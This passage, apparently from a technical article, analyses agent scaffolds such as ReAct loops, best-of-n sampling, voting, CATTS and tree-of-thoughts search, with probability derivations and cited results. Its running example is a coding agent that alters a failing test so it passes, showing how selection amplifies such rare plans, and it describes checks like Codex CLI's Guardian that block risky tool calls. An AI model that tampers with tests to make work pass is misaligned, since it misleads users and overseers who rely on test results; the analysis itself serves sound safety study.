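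The last row shows the most striking drop, which has more than one possible explanation. Verma and colleagues paired the tasks arbitrarily, and tasks about heating an object came with examples about putting one down, which never show the command for heating. Some of the drop may therefore come from models that produced a sensible plan but not the wording the game accepts. The drop also isn't specific to ReAct. When all the thoughts came at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% with examples from another type of task.

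Formatting problems also affected GPT-4o, which completed no ALFWorld games under any prompt because it put explanations before its commands and the scaffold couldn't parse them. On WebShop, no model exceeded 8% with any prompt. Bhambri and colleagues attribute this to examples that no longer resembled the queries, since they had to sample new ones. Scores this low make it hard to compare one kind of thought with another.

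The criticism of worked examples matters less for current agents. A modern coding agent typically gets a list of tools and the fields each call requires, and its model has been trained to produce such calls. Yao and colleagues found early evidence that training can improve ReAct's performance. With PaLM's smaller versions, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, but after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories it was the best. The experiments by Bhambri and colleagues used typed commands and worked examples, so we can't infer from them how fragile a trained tool-calling agent is.

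More generally, a sensible thought doesn't guarantee a sensible action. In Bhambri and colleagues' tests, the action after a thought was invalid 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bouzenia and Pradel found mismatches between thought and action in only 0.5% to 4.8% of coding agents' steps, but they were strongly associated with failure. The two studies measured different things, since an invalid action can still follow from the thought.

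### The loop in current coding agents

Rombaut's count of 7 plain ReAct loops among 13 agents left out Claude Code. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) used a leaked copy of its code to examine it alongside ten other coding agents, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, as of July 2026. They describe the ReAct loop as the basis of most current agent designs. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) compares Codex CLI and OpenCode with Ark, a much smaller research prototype. All three use a simple while loop in which the model's output determines the next tool call.

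The loop can be tiny. Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command shell. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on a standard set of software bugs are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. This suggests that a capable model needs little more than the loop to fix bugs, but the scores are self-reported and come from different models, so they don't show that the extra code in larger systems is useless.

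Some current scaffolds go slightly beyond one action at a time. OpenHands can run a batch of actions in parallel, but it executes all of them rather than choosing among them. Other scaffolds check an action before running it. In the version of Codex CLI that Rombaut examined, a second model called Guardian rates the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks calls rated above 80. Gemini CLI applies configurable rules that can allow a call, block it or require the user's approval. Such checks can reject an action, but they don't compare it with an alternative.

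### How a rare action accumulates

In a plain ReAct loop nothing stands between a proposal and its execution, so even an unlikely action will eventually run if the agent takes enough steps. If an action has probability $p$ at each of $n$ independent steps, the chance that the agent executes it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For plan D, with a 1% chance at each of 50 steps, this gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

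| Chance per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |

Small changes in the sampling settings therefore have large effects over a long run. At temperature 0.5, D had about a 0.02% chance of being drawn at each step, and about a 1% chance of being drawn at least once in 50 steps. At temperature 2, those chances were about 6% and 96%.

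Real steps aren't independent, because each one depends on the text that earlier steps left in the prompt. Suppose again that the model writes "the test itself looks wrong" in 10% of runs, but this time at the start, and that the thought stays in the context. D then has a 10% chance at every step of those runs and no chance in the others. The average chance per step is still 1%, but D is almost certain to occur at least once in those runs, so it occurs in only about 10% of runs overall.

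Dependence between steps can also increase the total chance that the agent executes D. If D has a 1% chance at each of the first 25 steps and a 5% chance at each of the next 25, after several repairs have failed, the agent executes it at least once in 78% of runs. A developer who measured D's probability only at the start of a task would greatly underestimate the risk.

The number of steps also depends on whether the actions succeed. Suppose a repair passes the test 90% of the time and a rewrite 80% of the time, and the run stops as soon as the test passes. Each step then has an 84% chance of ending the run, including one percentage point from D. Most runs end after a step or two, so D occurs in only about 1.2% of them (0.01 / 0.84). The 39.5% applies to long tasks in which D remains available throughout. Failing runs last longer, so rare actions have more chances to occur in them.

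Under greedy decoding, an agent always picks the most likely token, so it will execute D every time in a context where each step towards D is the most likely one, and never in other contexts.

A scaffold can lower the risk without generating any alternatives. AutoCodeRover, one of the agents in Rombaut's sample, gives the model only read-only search tools while it locates a bug, so D is impossible during that phase. A check that blocked 90% of attempts at D would reduce the chance of D per step from 1% to 0.1%, and over 50 steps from 39.5% to 4.9%. But a check designed to catch dangerous commands could miss an edit to a test file inside the user's own project.

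## Best-of-n sampling: many candidates, one chosen

Best-of-n sampling compares alternatives, which a ReAct loop does not do. The scaffold draws $n$ candidates independently from the model's proposal distribution, a scorer rates them, and the scaffold keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Whole runs and single steps

A candidate can be a whole trajectory:

1. The scaffold makes $n$ copies of the task, all in the same starting state.
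2. The agent works through each copy to the end without seeing the others.
3. The scorer rates each finished run, or only its result, such as a patch.
4. The scaffold keeps the highest-scoring result and discards the rest.

A candidate can also be a single action. The scaffold then proposes $n$ actions at every step, scores them, selects one and executes it.

Sampling $n$ complete runs requires a task that the scaffold can copy, which rules out a live conversation with a customer, but it lets the scorer test finished results. Sampling $n$ actions at each step works on a live system, but the scorer must judge each action before its consequences are known, and a bad choice stays in the prompt for the rest of the run. For a 20-step task with $n=5$, both methods need about 100 model calls.

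### Which candidate wins

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability that each candidate wins. Suppose no two plans have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores at most as high as plan $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all $n$ score at most as high as $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$. Some of those cases contain no $y$ at all, because every draw scored lower, and they have probability $F^-(y)^n$. In the remaining cases $y$ is the highest-scoring candidate:

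$$\pi_n(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

In the failing-test example, the candidates rank C, B, A, D from lowest to highest score. A single draw has probability 0.99 of scoring no higher than A and probability 0.29 of scoring lower than A. From n draws, A is therefore chosen with probability $0.99^n-0.29^n$, and D with probability $1-0.99^n$.

| Candidates drawn | A: repair | B: rewrite | C: ask | D: alter the test |
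|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 2.4% | 0.006% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | under 0.001% | almost 0 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 99.3% |

With three candidates, selection mostly does what the developer wanted, since A replaces B and C. A's chance of winning peaks at 95.4% with four candidates. With more than four, only D's chance rises, and the true value of the choice falls. These results depend only on the order of the scores, so the table would be the same if D scored 0.91 instead of 1.0.

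### A limit that holds for any scorer

Take any class of plans, such as all plans that tamper with a test, and let $p$ be the probability that a single draw belongs to it. The scaffold can choose a plan from this class only if the model generated one. All $n$ draws miss the class with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{the choice is in the class})\;\le\;1-(1-p)^n\;\le\;np.$$

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the limit holds even if the scorer is broken or hostile, or if the scaffold picks by vote. D reaches the first limit exactly, because the scorer ranks it above everything else. The simpler limit $np$ gives 10% for D at $n=10$, close to the true 9.6%, but from $n=100$ it is useless because it is at least 100%.

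A developer who doesn't trust the scorer can use this limit to choose $n$. To keep D's chance below 5% whatever the scorer does, the scaffold may draw at most five candidates. If each draw has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given plan, a scaffold that draws 1,000 candidates will choose that plan at most 0.1% of the time, even if the plan is brilliant. Quantilizers, which a later section covers, build on the same limit.

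The limit holds only if every draw comes from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a scaffold that asks for a list of different plans. It also applies only to the candidate the scaffold chooses, not to the ones it runs while scoring. If the scaffold scores 100 candidates by running each in a copy of the repository, it will alter the test in at least one copy 63.4% of the time, even if it then picks A.

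A scaffold that selects among five candidates at each of 50 steps makes 250 draws. If each draw has a constant 1% chance of being D, the agent executes D at least once in up to $1-0.99^{250}$, or 91.9%, of runs, compared with 39.5% for a plain ReAct loop.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers often describe the effect of best-of-n by the KL divergence between the distribution of the winner, $\pi_n$, and the original proposal distribution $\pi$:

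$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_n(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

This is the average, over the plans chosen, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each plan's probability. By the limit above, no factor exceeds $n$, so the divergence can't exceed $\log n$. The usual formula is lower by almost 1:

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Each candidate has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of single draws it would beat. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and the rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the single-draw distribution is therefore $\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$.

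Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) and several earlier papers give it as an equality. The derivation of the equality assumes that ranks are continuous, so every additional draw could be better than all the earlier ones. In practice, a draw can repeat an earlier plan, so selection gains nothing from it.

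The counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the better outcome with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so it can at most double that outcome's probability, from 50% to 100%. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

| n | Usual formula | Exact KL, two outcomes | Exact KL, failing test | Limit on win rate | Exact win rate, failing test |
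|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 2.39 | 99.0% | 86.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The formula is nearly exact when repeated outputs are very unlikely. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For long texts with probabilities below one in a billion, that is at most about 0.00002 nats at $n=100$. The bound also assumes that different texts get different scores. A test suite that only reports pass or fail gives just two scores, however long the programs are, so the bound doesn't apply.

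The win rate in the table is the chance that the winner of best-of-n scores higher than a fresh single draw. A tie counts as half a win. Without ties, each of the $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to score highest, and $n$ of them belong to best-of-n, so the win rate is $n/(n+1)$. Beirami and colleagues show that $n/(n+1)$ is also an upper bound, because ties reduce the win rate. In their two-outcome example, the win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the fresh draws also give the better outcome and best-of-n can at most tie them. The win rate uses the same scorer that picked the winner, so D counts as a win over A.

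According to *BoNBoN*, the win rate of best-of-n is within one percentage point of the highest that any change to the distribution could achieve at the same KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence implies the original model's abilities are largely intact. This is weak assurance about rare plans, because their probabilities can change greatly even when the divergence is small. In the failing-test example, the divergence at $n=10$ is only 0.45 nats, yet plan D is almost ten times as likely as under the original model.

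The divergence can become much larger when the scaffold selects at every step. Beirami and colleagues prove that the bound for a single selection must then be multiplied by the expected number of selections. With $n=5$ and 20 steps, the bound is 20 × 0.81, or about 16 nats. By the usual formula, a scaffold that selects among whole runs would need about 30 million runs to reach the same bound. This is because five options at each of 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences, and the scaffold that selects at every step generates only a tiny fraction of them.

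A scaffold can also keep drawing, with no fixed $n$, until a candidate's score reaches a threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat. If a single draw reaches the threshold with probability $w$, the method takes $1/w$ draws on average and multiplies the probability of every acceptable plan by $1/w$. With a threshold of 0.9, A and D are acceptable, and the scaffold needs 1.4 draws on average and chooses D in 1.4% of cases. With a threshold of 0.95, it needs 100 draws on average and always chooses D. Rewind-and-repeat raises the score more than best-of-n for the same number of draws, but in Beirami and colleagues' examples best-of-n gets more wins for the same divergence.

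### Coverage and how it grows

Coverage is the chance that at least one generated candidate is good, and it is usually measured with pass@k. If each of $k$ independent attempts at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, coverage is $1-(1-p)^k$. A scaffold that chooses among these candidates can't choose a good plan more often than this. The same limit applies to any other class of plans, with $p$ as the chance that one attempt produces a plan in that class. Drawing more candidates therefore brings in rare bad plans at the same rate as equally rare good ones.

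Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so evaluators draw $N$ samples, count the $C$ correct ones, and compute the share of all groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct sample:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

With 2 correct samples out of 10, the counting formula estimates pass@3 as 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Inserting the estimate $p=0.2$ into the first formula gives 49%. On average, the counting formula is correct, while inserting an estimated $p$ into the first formula gives a result that is too low.

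*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models it tested are old, but few later studies have drawn as many samples.

| Model and task | One sample | Many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | 15.9% | 56% with 250 |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 7.1% with 10,000 |
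| Pythia-160M, MATH (word problems) | 0.27% | 57% with 10,000 |
| Eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% | 0% with 10,000 |

In the first row, each sample is a whole trajectory of an agent that uses Moatless Tools. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43% of these bugs. The comparison favours repeated sampling because it counts a bug as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the benchmark's tests, and an agent working on a new bug may have no such tests. Still, sampling could save money. Five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the bugs for about \$11 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for \$39. On MATH, a sample counts as correct if its final answer is right, so the 57% for a very small model may include many lucky guesses. The last row shows that sampling can't supply a plan to which the model gives almost no probability.

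The chance that every sample fails on a given problem shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems solved by at least one sample, grows much more slowly. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of solving a problem in the easy half of a benchmark and a 0.1% chance in the hard half. Coverage is 15% with one sample, 49% with 10, 55% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. The first ten samples solve nearly all of the easy half, so later gains come mostly from the hard half.

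Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work this out for a continuous range of difficulties. If the density of problems with success probability $p$ is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, then for large $k$

$$-\log(\text{coverage})\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

for some constant $a$. A smaller $b$ means more very hard problems and slower growth. The data fit this account well: Llama 3 8B had no such tail of very hard cases in one set of experiments, and its success rate there rose faster than the formula allows. But the shape of the curve alone doesn't prove the cause. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gets similar curves from a mix of easy and difficult problems, and also from attempts that are correlated with each other.

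Predicting coverage for more samples than were drawn is risky. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that $n$ samples per problem determine average coverage only up to $k=n$, unless one makes an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Adding more problems doesn't help. Suppose 40% of problems remain unsolved after 10 samples each. If those problems are impossible for the model, 40% will remain unsolved after 100 samples. If instead all the problems are equally hard, only 0.01% will ($0.4^{10}$). The full record of how many samples succeeded on each problem narrows this range, but often not by much. Singh and Singh used 16 samples per problem to bound the failure rate at 1,000 samples on four of Brown and colleagues' data sets. The highest and lowest possible rates differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the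 worst.

### Voting instead of scoring

A scaffold without a scorer can choose the most frequent candidate. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this for questions with a short final answer. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer many times, and the scaffold ignores the reasoning and counts the answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$:

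$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb 1(a_i=a).$$

Choosing the most common answer among 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to 74.4%, from 56.5% with a single greedily decoded answer. Greedy decoding doesn't always lead to the answer with the highest total probability. Voting estimates that total, since every sampled line of reasoning that ends in the same answer adds to its count. As the number of samples grows, voting becomes more likely to pick the most probable answer, much as lowering the temperature towards 0 makes the most probable token more likely to be picked. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%).

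Voting rarely selects an uncommon candidate, while taking the highest score selects one whenever it appears and outscores the rest. Among 100 samples from the failing-test example, A gets about 70 votes, B about 25 and D about one. B ties with or overtakes A less than once in 100,000 attempts, so voting almost always returns A. Taking the highest score from the same 100 samples returns D 63.4% of the time. In 50-step runs with five candidates per step and ties broken at random, D wins the vote in about 0.03% of steps, and the agent executes it at least once in 1.7% of runs. If the agent takes the highest score instead, it executes D at least once in 91.9% of runs.

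The same property prevents voting from finding a rare good answer. Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 40% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, with the rest scattered. Out of 1,000 samples, about 300 are right, but the vote almost always goes to that wrong answer. On *HARP* (2024), a maths benchmark, 64 samples raised coverage from 57.3% to 85.7%, while voting reached only 66.3%. In Brown and colleagues' tests of Llama-3-8B on MATH, increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting or reward models rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, because these methods often failed to recognise the right answer when the model had generated it.

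Voting also requires the scaffold to recognize when two candidates are equivalent, which is easy for numbers but hard for patches. If the 70% for plan A were split among ten wordings with 7% each, while plan B always had the same wording, B would win a count of identical texts.

When one candidate is far ahead, further samples are mostly wasted. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions adaptive-consistency, a variant that stops sampling once there is a clear majority.

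### CATTS: extra computation where the votes disagree

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, apply voting to the single steps of an agent that operates websites. Their method, CATTS, uses disagreement to decide when a vote isn't enough. At each step:

1. The model reads the page's HTML and proposes an action, such as a click or a search, $N$ times.
2. A language model groups proposals that mean the same thing, such as "N/A" and "Not found".
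3. The scaffold computes the share of votes $p(a)$ for each group and, from the shares, a measure of disagreement.
4. If disagreement is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the scaffold runs the action with the most votes. Otherwise it calls an arbiter, which is the same model with a prompt that lists the candidates and asks it to pick one.

One version measures disagreement by entropy, $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$, which is 0 when all votes agree. The other uses 1 minus the margin between the two highest vote shares. If four of five votes go to one action and one to another, the margin is 0.6 and disagreement is 0.4, which is below a threshold of $\tau=0.5$, so the vote stands. A three-to-two split gives a disagreement of 0.8, so the scaffold calls the arbiter.

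Lee and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, where a program checks the outcome, and 300 from Online-Mind2Web, where a language model judges it. The table gives success rates and average tokens per task, most of which the model reads rather than writes.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
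| One action per step | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Vote among 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Vote among 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |
| Arbiter at every step, 5 candidates | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS with margin, 5 candidates | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |
| CATTS with entropy, 5 candidates | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |

Voting made the agent perform worse on Online-Mind2Web, and adding votes increased the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that equivalent actions split the vote. In a separate test on GoBrowse, a set of easier web tasks, success fell from 83.3% with one candidate to 80.1% with 32 when the scaffold didn't group equivalent actions. Grouping helped, but success with 16 candidates was 82.1%, still slightly lower than with one, so split votes may not fully explain the drop.

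Calling the arbiter at every step also gives it chances to overrule a correct majority. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct, but the arbiter chose the tenth, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the run failed. Across 495 runs, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of those where the arbiter never overruled a clear majority and in 35.0% of those where it did so at least once. Some of this gap could arise because harder tasks give the arbiter more occasions to overrule. In about 40% of steps, all ten candidates were the same action, so the gate can skip the arbiter there.

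The headline gain of 11.8 points on Online-Mind2Web is relative to voting, which did worse there than no selection at all. Compared with taking one action per step, CATTS gained about 9 points on each benchmark and used four to five times as many tokens. The table reports the best of seven thresholds, chosen on the same tasks that produced the scores. This is itself best-of-n selection on a noisy score, so it makes the chosen threshold look better than it is. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%, above the 43.2% that voting reached at its best. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run.

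With other models on WebArena-Lite, the gain over voting varied. The success rate rose from 42.2% to 44.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a difference of about three tasks, and from 34.5% to 40.6% with Qwen3.5-122B.

In the failing-test example, D is among the five candidates in 4.9% of steps. In a quarter of those steps, the other four candidates agree, so with a margin threshold of 0.5 the vote stands and D is rejected. In the rest, about 3.7% of all steps, the arbiter receives a list that includes D, and its choice determines whether the agent alters the test.

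## Tree of thoughts: scoring and pruning partial plans

A scaffold that samples whole plans can reject a bad one only after the model has finished writing it. Tree of thoughts scores incomplete plans, drops the ones with low scores and extends the rest. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Tree of Thoughts*, drawing on work from the 1950s by Newell, Shaw and Simon, who described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions.

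### Four design choices

A thought in this method is one step of a plan. A state is the task together with the thoughts chosen so far. To apply the method to a new task, a developer makes four choices:

1. **The size of a thought.** It can be a word in a crossword, one equation in an arithmetic puzzle or a paragraph of a writing plan. A thought should be small enough for the model to write several good and different ones, and large enough for a scorer to judge. A single token is usually too small to judge.
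2. **How the model generates thoughts.** The scaffold can draw $k$ independent samples or ask for a list in one call. Yao and colleagues sample paragraphs, which tend to differ anyway, and ask for lists when thoughts are short and samples would often repeat.
3. **How the scorer rates states.** The scorer is the language model itself with a different prompt. It can value each state separately, with a number or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also compare all the states and vote for the most promising, which suits tasks such as writing, where a number is hard to give.
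4. **The order of the search.** Breadth-first search keeps the $b$ best states at each depth and extends them together. Depth-first search extends the most promising state until it is complete or its score falls to a threshold, then returns to the previous state and tries the next option.

In breadth-first search, let $S_{t-1}$ be the set of states kept after step $t-1$, and let $G(s,k)$ be the $k$ thoughts that the model generates from state $s$. The scaffold forms every extension and keeps the $b$ with the highest values:

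$$S'_t=\{[s,z] : s\in S_{t-1},\ z\in G(s,k)\},\qquad S_t=\underset{S\subset S'_t,\ |S|=b}{\arg\max}\ \sum_{s\in S}V(s).$$

After the last step, the model writes the answer from the highest-scoring state. The search happens entirely in text, so the agent executes nothing until the search has finished.

### One puzzle, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to get 24, using each number exactly once. Each thought is one equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts complete a game.

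The example below starts with 4, 9, 10 and 13. For brevity, it shows only five first steps and keeps two, whereas Yao and colleagues kept five states per step and had the model rate each one three times. The ratings are invented, with 2 points for "sure", 1 for "maybe" and 0 for "impossible".

| First step | Numbers left | Three ratings | Score | Kept? | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
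| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, maybe | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, maybe, maybe | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | maybe, maybe, maybe | 3 | No | Yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | maybe, maybe, impossible | 2 | No | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0 | No | No |

The model now proposes second steps from both surviving states. From 4, 4, 10 it might propose 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. From 6, 9, 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6, and 6 + 9 = 15, which leaves 13 and 15. The scorer rates the two states that contain 4 and 6 as "sure", and the scaffold keeps them. The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the model combines the three equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

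Both partial plans the scaffold kept ended in the same equation, so keeping the second gained nothing here. The scaffold also dropped the partial plan with 3, 4 and 9 remaining, which leads to a different solution, 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)).

### The 2023 results

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 games that people take a long time to solve. In the table, "chain" means a chain of thought, in which the model writes the three equations and the answer in a single output.

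| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 chains, picked with knowledge of the answer | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one state per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five states per step | 74% |

About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation. In the example above, a chain that starts with 4 + 9 can't succeed whatever follows, and a model that writes straight through can't go back and change that step.

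The fairest comparison is between the tree with five states and the best of 100 chains. The tree generated about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 chains about 6,700, but the tree cost more (\$0.74 against \$0.47). Picking the best chain required checking the answers, which a calculator can do in this game.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and the Game of 24 was never hard for ordinary software, which can try every combination. The method also helped much less on tasks that GPT-4 could already do, such as a set of 100 GSM8K maths problems, where it raised the score from 86% to 90%.

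### Why choosing at each step reaches rarer plans

Suppose plan D in the failing-test example has the agent open the test file for editing and then remove the check. If each of these two steps has a probability of 10% when the agent reaches it, the whole plan still has a probability of 1%.

A scaffold that samples five whole plans has a 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, chance of generating D. A scaffold can generate the same number of steps by drawing five first steps, keeping one, and then drawing five second steps. The first step of D is among the first five candidates with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the scorer always picks that step when it appears, D's second step then has the same 41% chance of appearing, so the scaffold generates D with probability 0.41², or 16.8%.

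For a plan of $T$ steps with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$, with $k$ samples and one survivor per step, the chance of finding the plan is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-(1-p_t)^k\bigr)\;\le\;k^T\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t.$$

The product on the right is the probability that the model writes the plan in a single draw. Stepwise selection can therefore multiply a plan's probability by up to $k^T$, whereas best-of-n over whole plans can multiply it by at most $n$. Keeping more partial plans after pruning doesn't raise the limit, because a tree with $k$ independent samples per state contains at most $k^T$ complete plans.

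| Steps, each with probability 0.1 | One draw | Five whole plans | Five draws per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 1.2% |

With five steps, the plan becomes about 1,150 times as likely as in a single draw. This factor approaches its limit of 5⁵, or 3,125, only when each step is very unlikely.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap. At each of $n$ steps, the model has an even chance of making progress or reaching a dead end. An algorithm that samples whole runs needs on the order of $2^n$ runs, while one that returns to the last good state after each dead end needs $2n$ steps on average. For $n = 20$, that is about a million runs compared with 40 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) also proves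 that selecting at each step can take exponentially less computation than selecting among whole outputs. Both results require a scorer that gives the true value of every partial plan.

The calculation applies to any plan whose early steps the scorer favours, so a search can find a way to cheat on the test as well as an excellent repair that the model would almost never write in one attempt.

### How a wrong early score removes good plans

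If the scorer rejects the first step of a plan, breadth-first search never generates the rest. In the two-step example, a scorer that picks the first step at random gives the scaffold a 4.1% chance of finding the plan (0.1 × 0.41), slightly worse than the 4.9% chance from generating five whole plans. To beat that, the scorer has to keep the right first step at least 29% of the time when it appears.

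That requirement is easy to meet, but scoring errors accumulate over longer plans. Suppose a good plan has five steps, the model generates each correct step with probability 0.6, and at each of the first four steps the scorer keeps the correct candidate 90% of the time when it appears. Sampling five whole plans finds the good plan 33% of the time, while stepwise selection with five candidates per step finds it 62% of the time. With 50 candidates, the rates are 98% and 66%. Stepwise selection cannot exceed 0.9⁴, or 66%, however many candidates the model generates, because the scorer has four chances to discard the good plan.

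Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this pattern in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models. Their search generated eight candidate steps for each path it kept and ranked them with a trained scorer. With one completed solution per problem, search guided by a process reward model, which scores individual steps, had coverage over 20 percentage points higher than ordinary sampling on GSM8K. With 32 solutions per problem, its coverage was about 5 points lower than ordinary sampling on GSM8K and nearly 30 points lower on MATH, a harder set.

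They then examined the failed searches that used another type of scorer, trained to predict whether a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had generated one or more usable partial solutions at some step and then discarded them all.

Coverage overstates how well ordinary sampling works, since an agent with 32 solutions still has to pick one. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) makes a stricter comparison, testing tree search against best-of-n, in which the scorer picks one solution. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, tree search still did not beat best-of-n and used more compute. Both studies used small models, so their results may not carry over to stronger ones.

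Adding candidates can make the best one less likely to get the highest score, because each extra bad plan is another chance for a lucky score. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) models each score as the true value plus a bias and random noise. Suppose one partial plan is good, the others are all equally bad, and the gap in true value is twice the standard deviation of the noise. Without bias, the good plan gets the highest score 92% of the time against one bad plan, 67% against nine and 32% against 99.

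Keeping more states helps because the scaffold then discards a good plan only if several bad ones outscore it. Joo and Klabjan also propose keeping states that differ from one another, in case the scorer is wrong about a whole group of similar ones. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary search guided by step scores, and their method had the best result in 14 of 16 settings.

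It isn't clear whether early or late scores are less reliable. Joo and Klabjan assume that early scores are the noisiest because the answer is still many steps away, but *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* found that scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

### Going back: depth-first search and crosswords

Depth-first search can recover from a bad step by returning to an earlier state. Yao and colleagues used it on 20 small crosswords, where each thought filled in one word. If the model judged that any remaining clue had become impossible, the scaffold abandoned that branch and went back. The search stopped after 100 steps.

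| Crossword method | Words correct | Crosswords solved |
|---|---|---|
| One chain | 15.6% | 1% (average of 10 samples) |
| Depth-first search | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Same, but with the best state picked by someone who knows the answer | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without going back | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Pruning helped overall, but it also removed correct solutions. GPT-4 took "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda" and rejected states that contained it. The version without pruning reached the correct solution in four crosswords, three of which the normal version couldn't solve within its 100 steps. It output only one of the four because its rule for choosing the final state was also imperfect.

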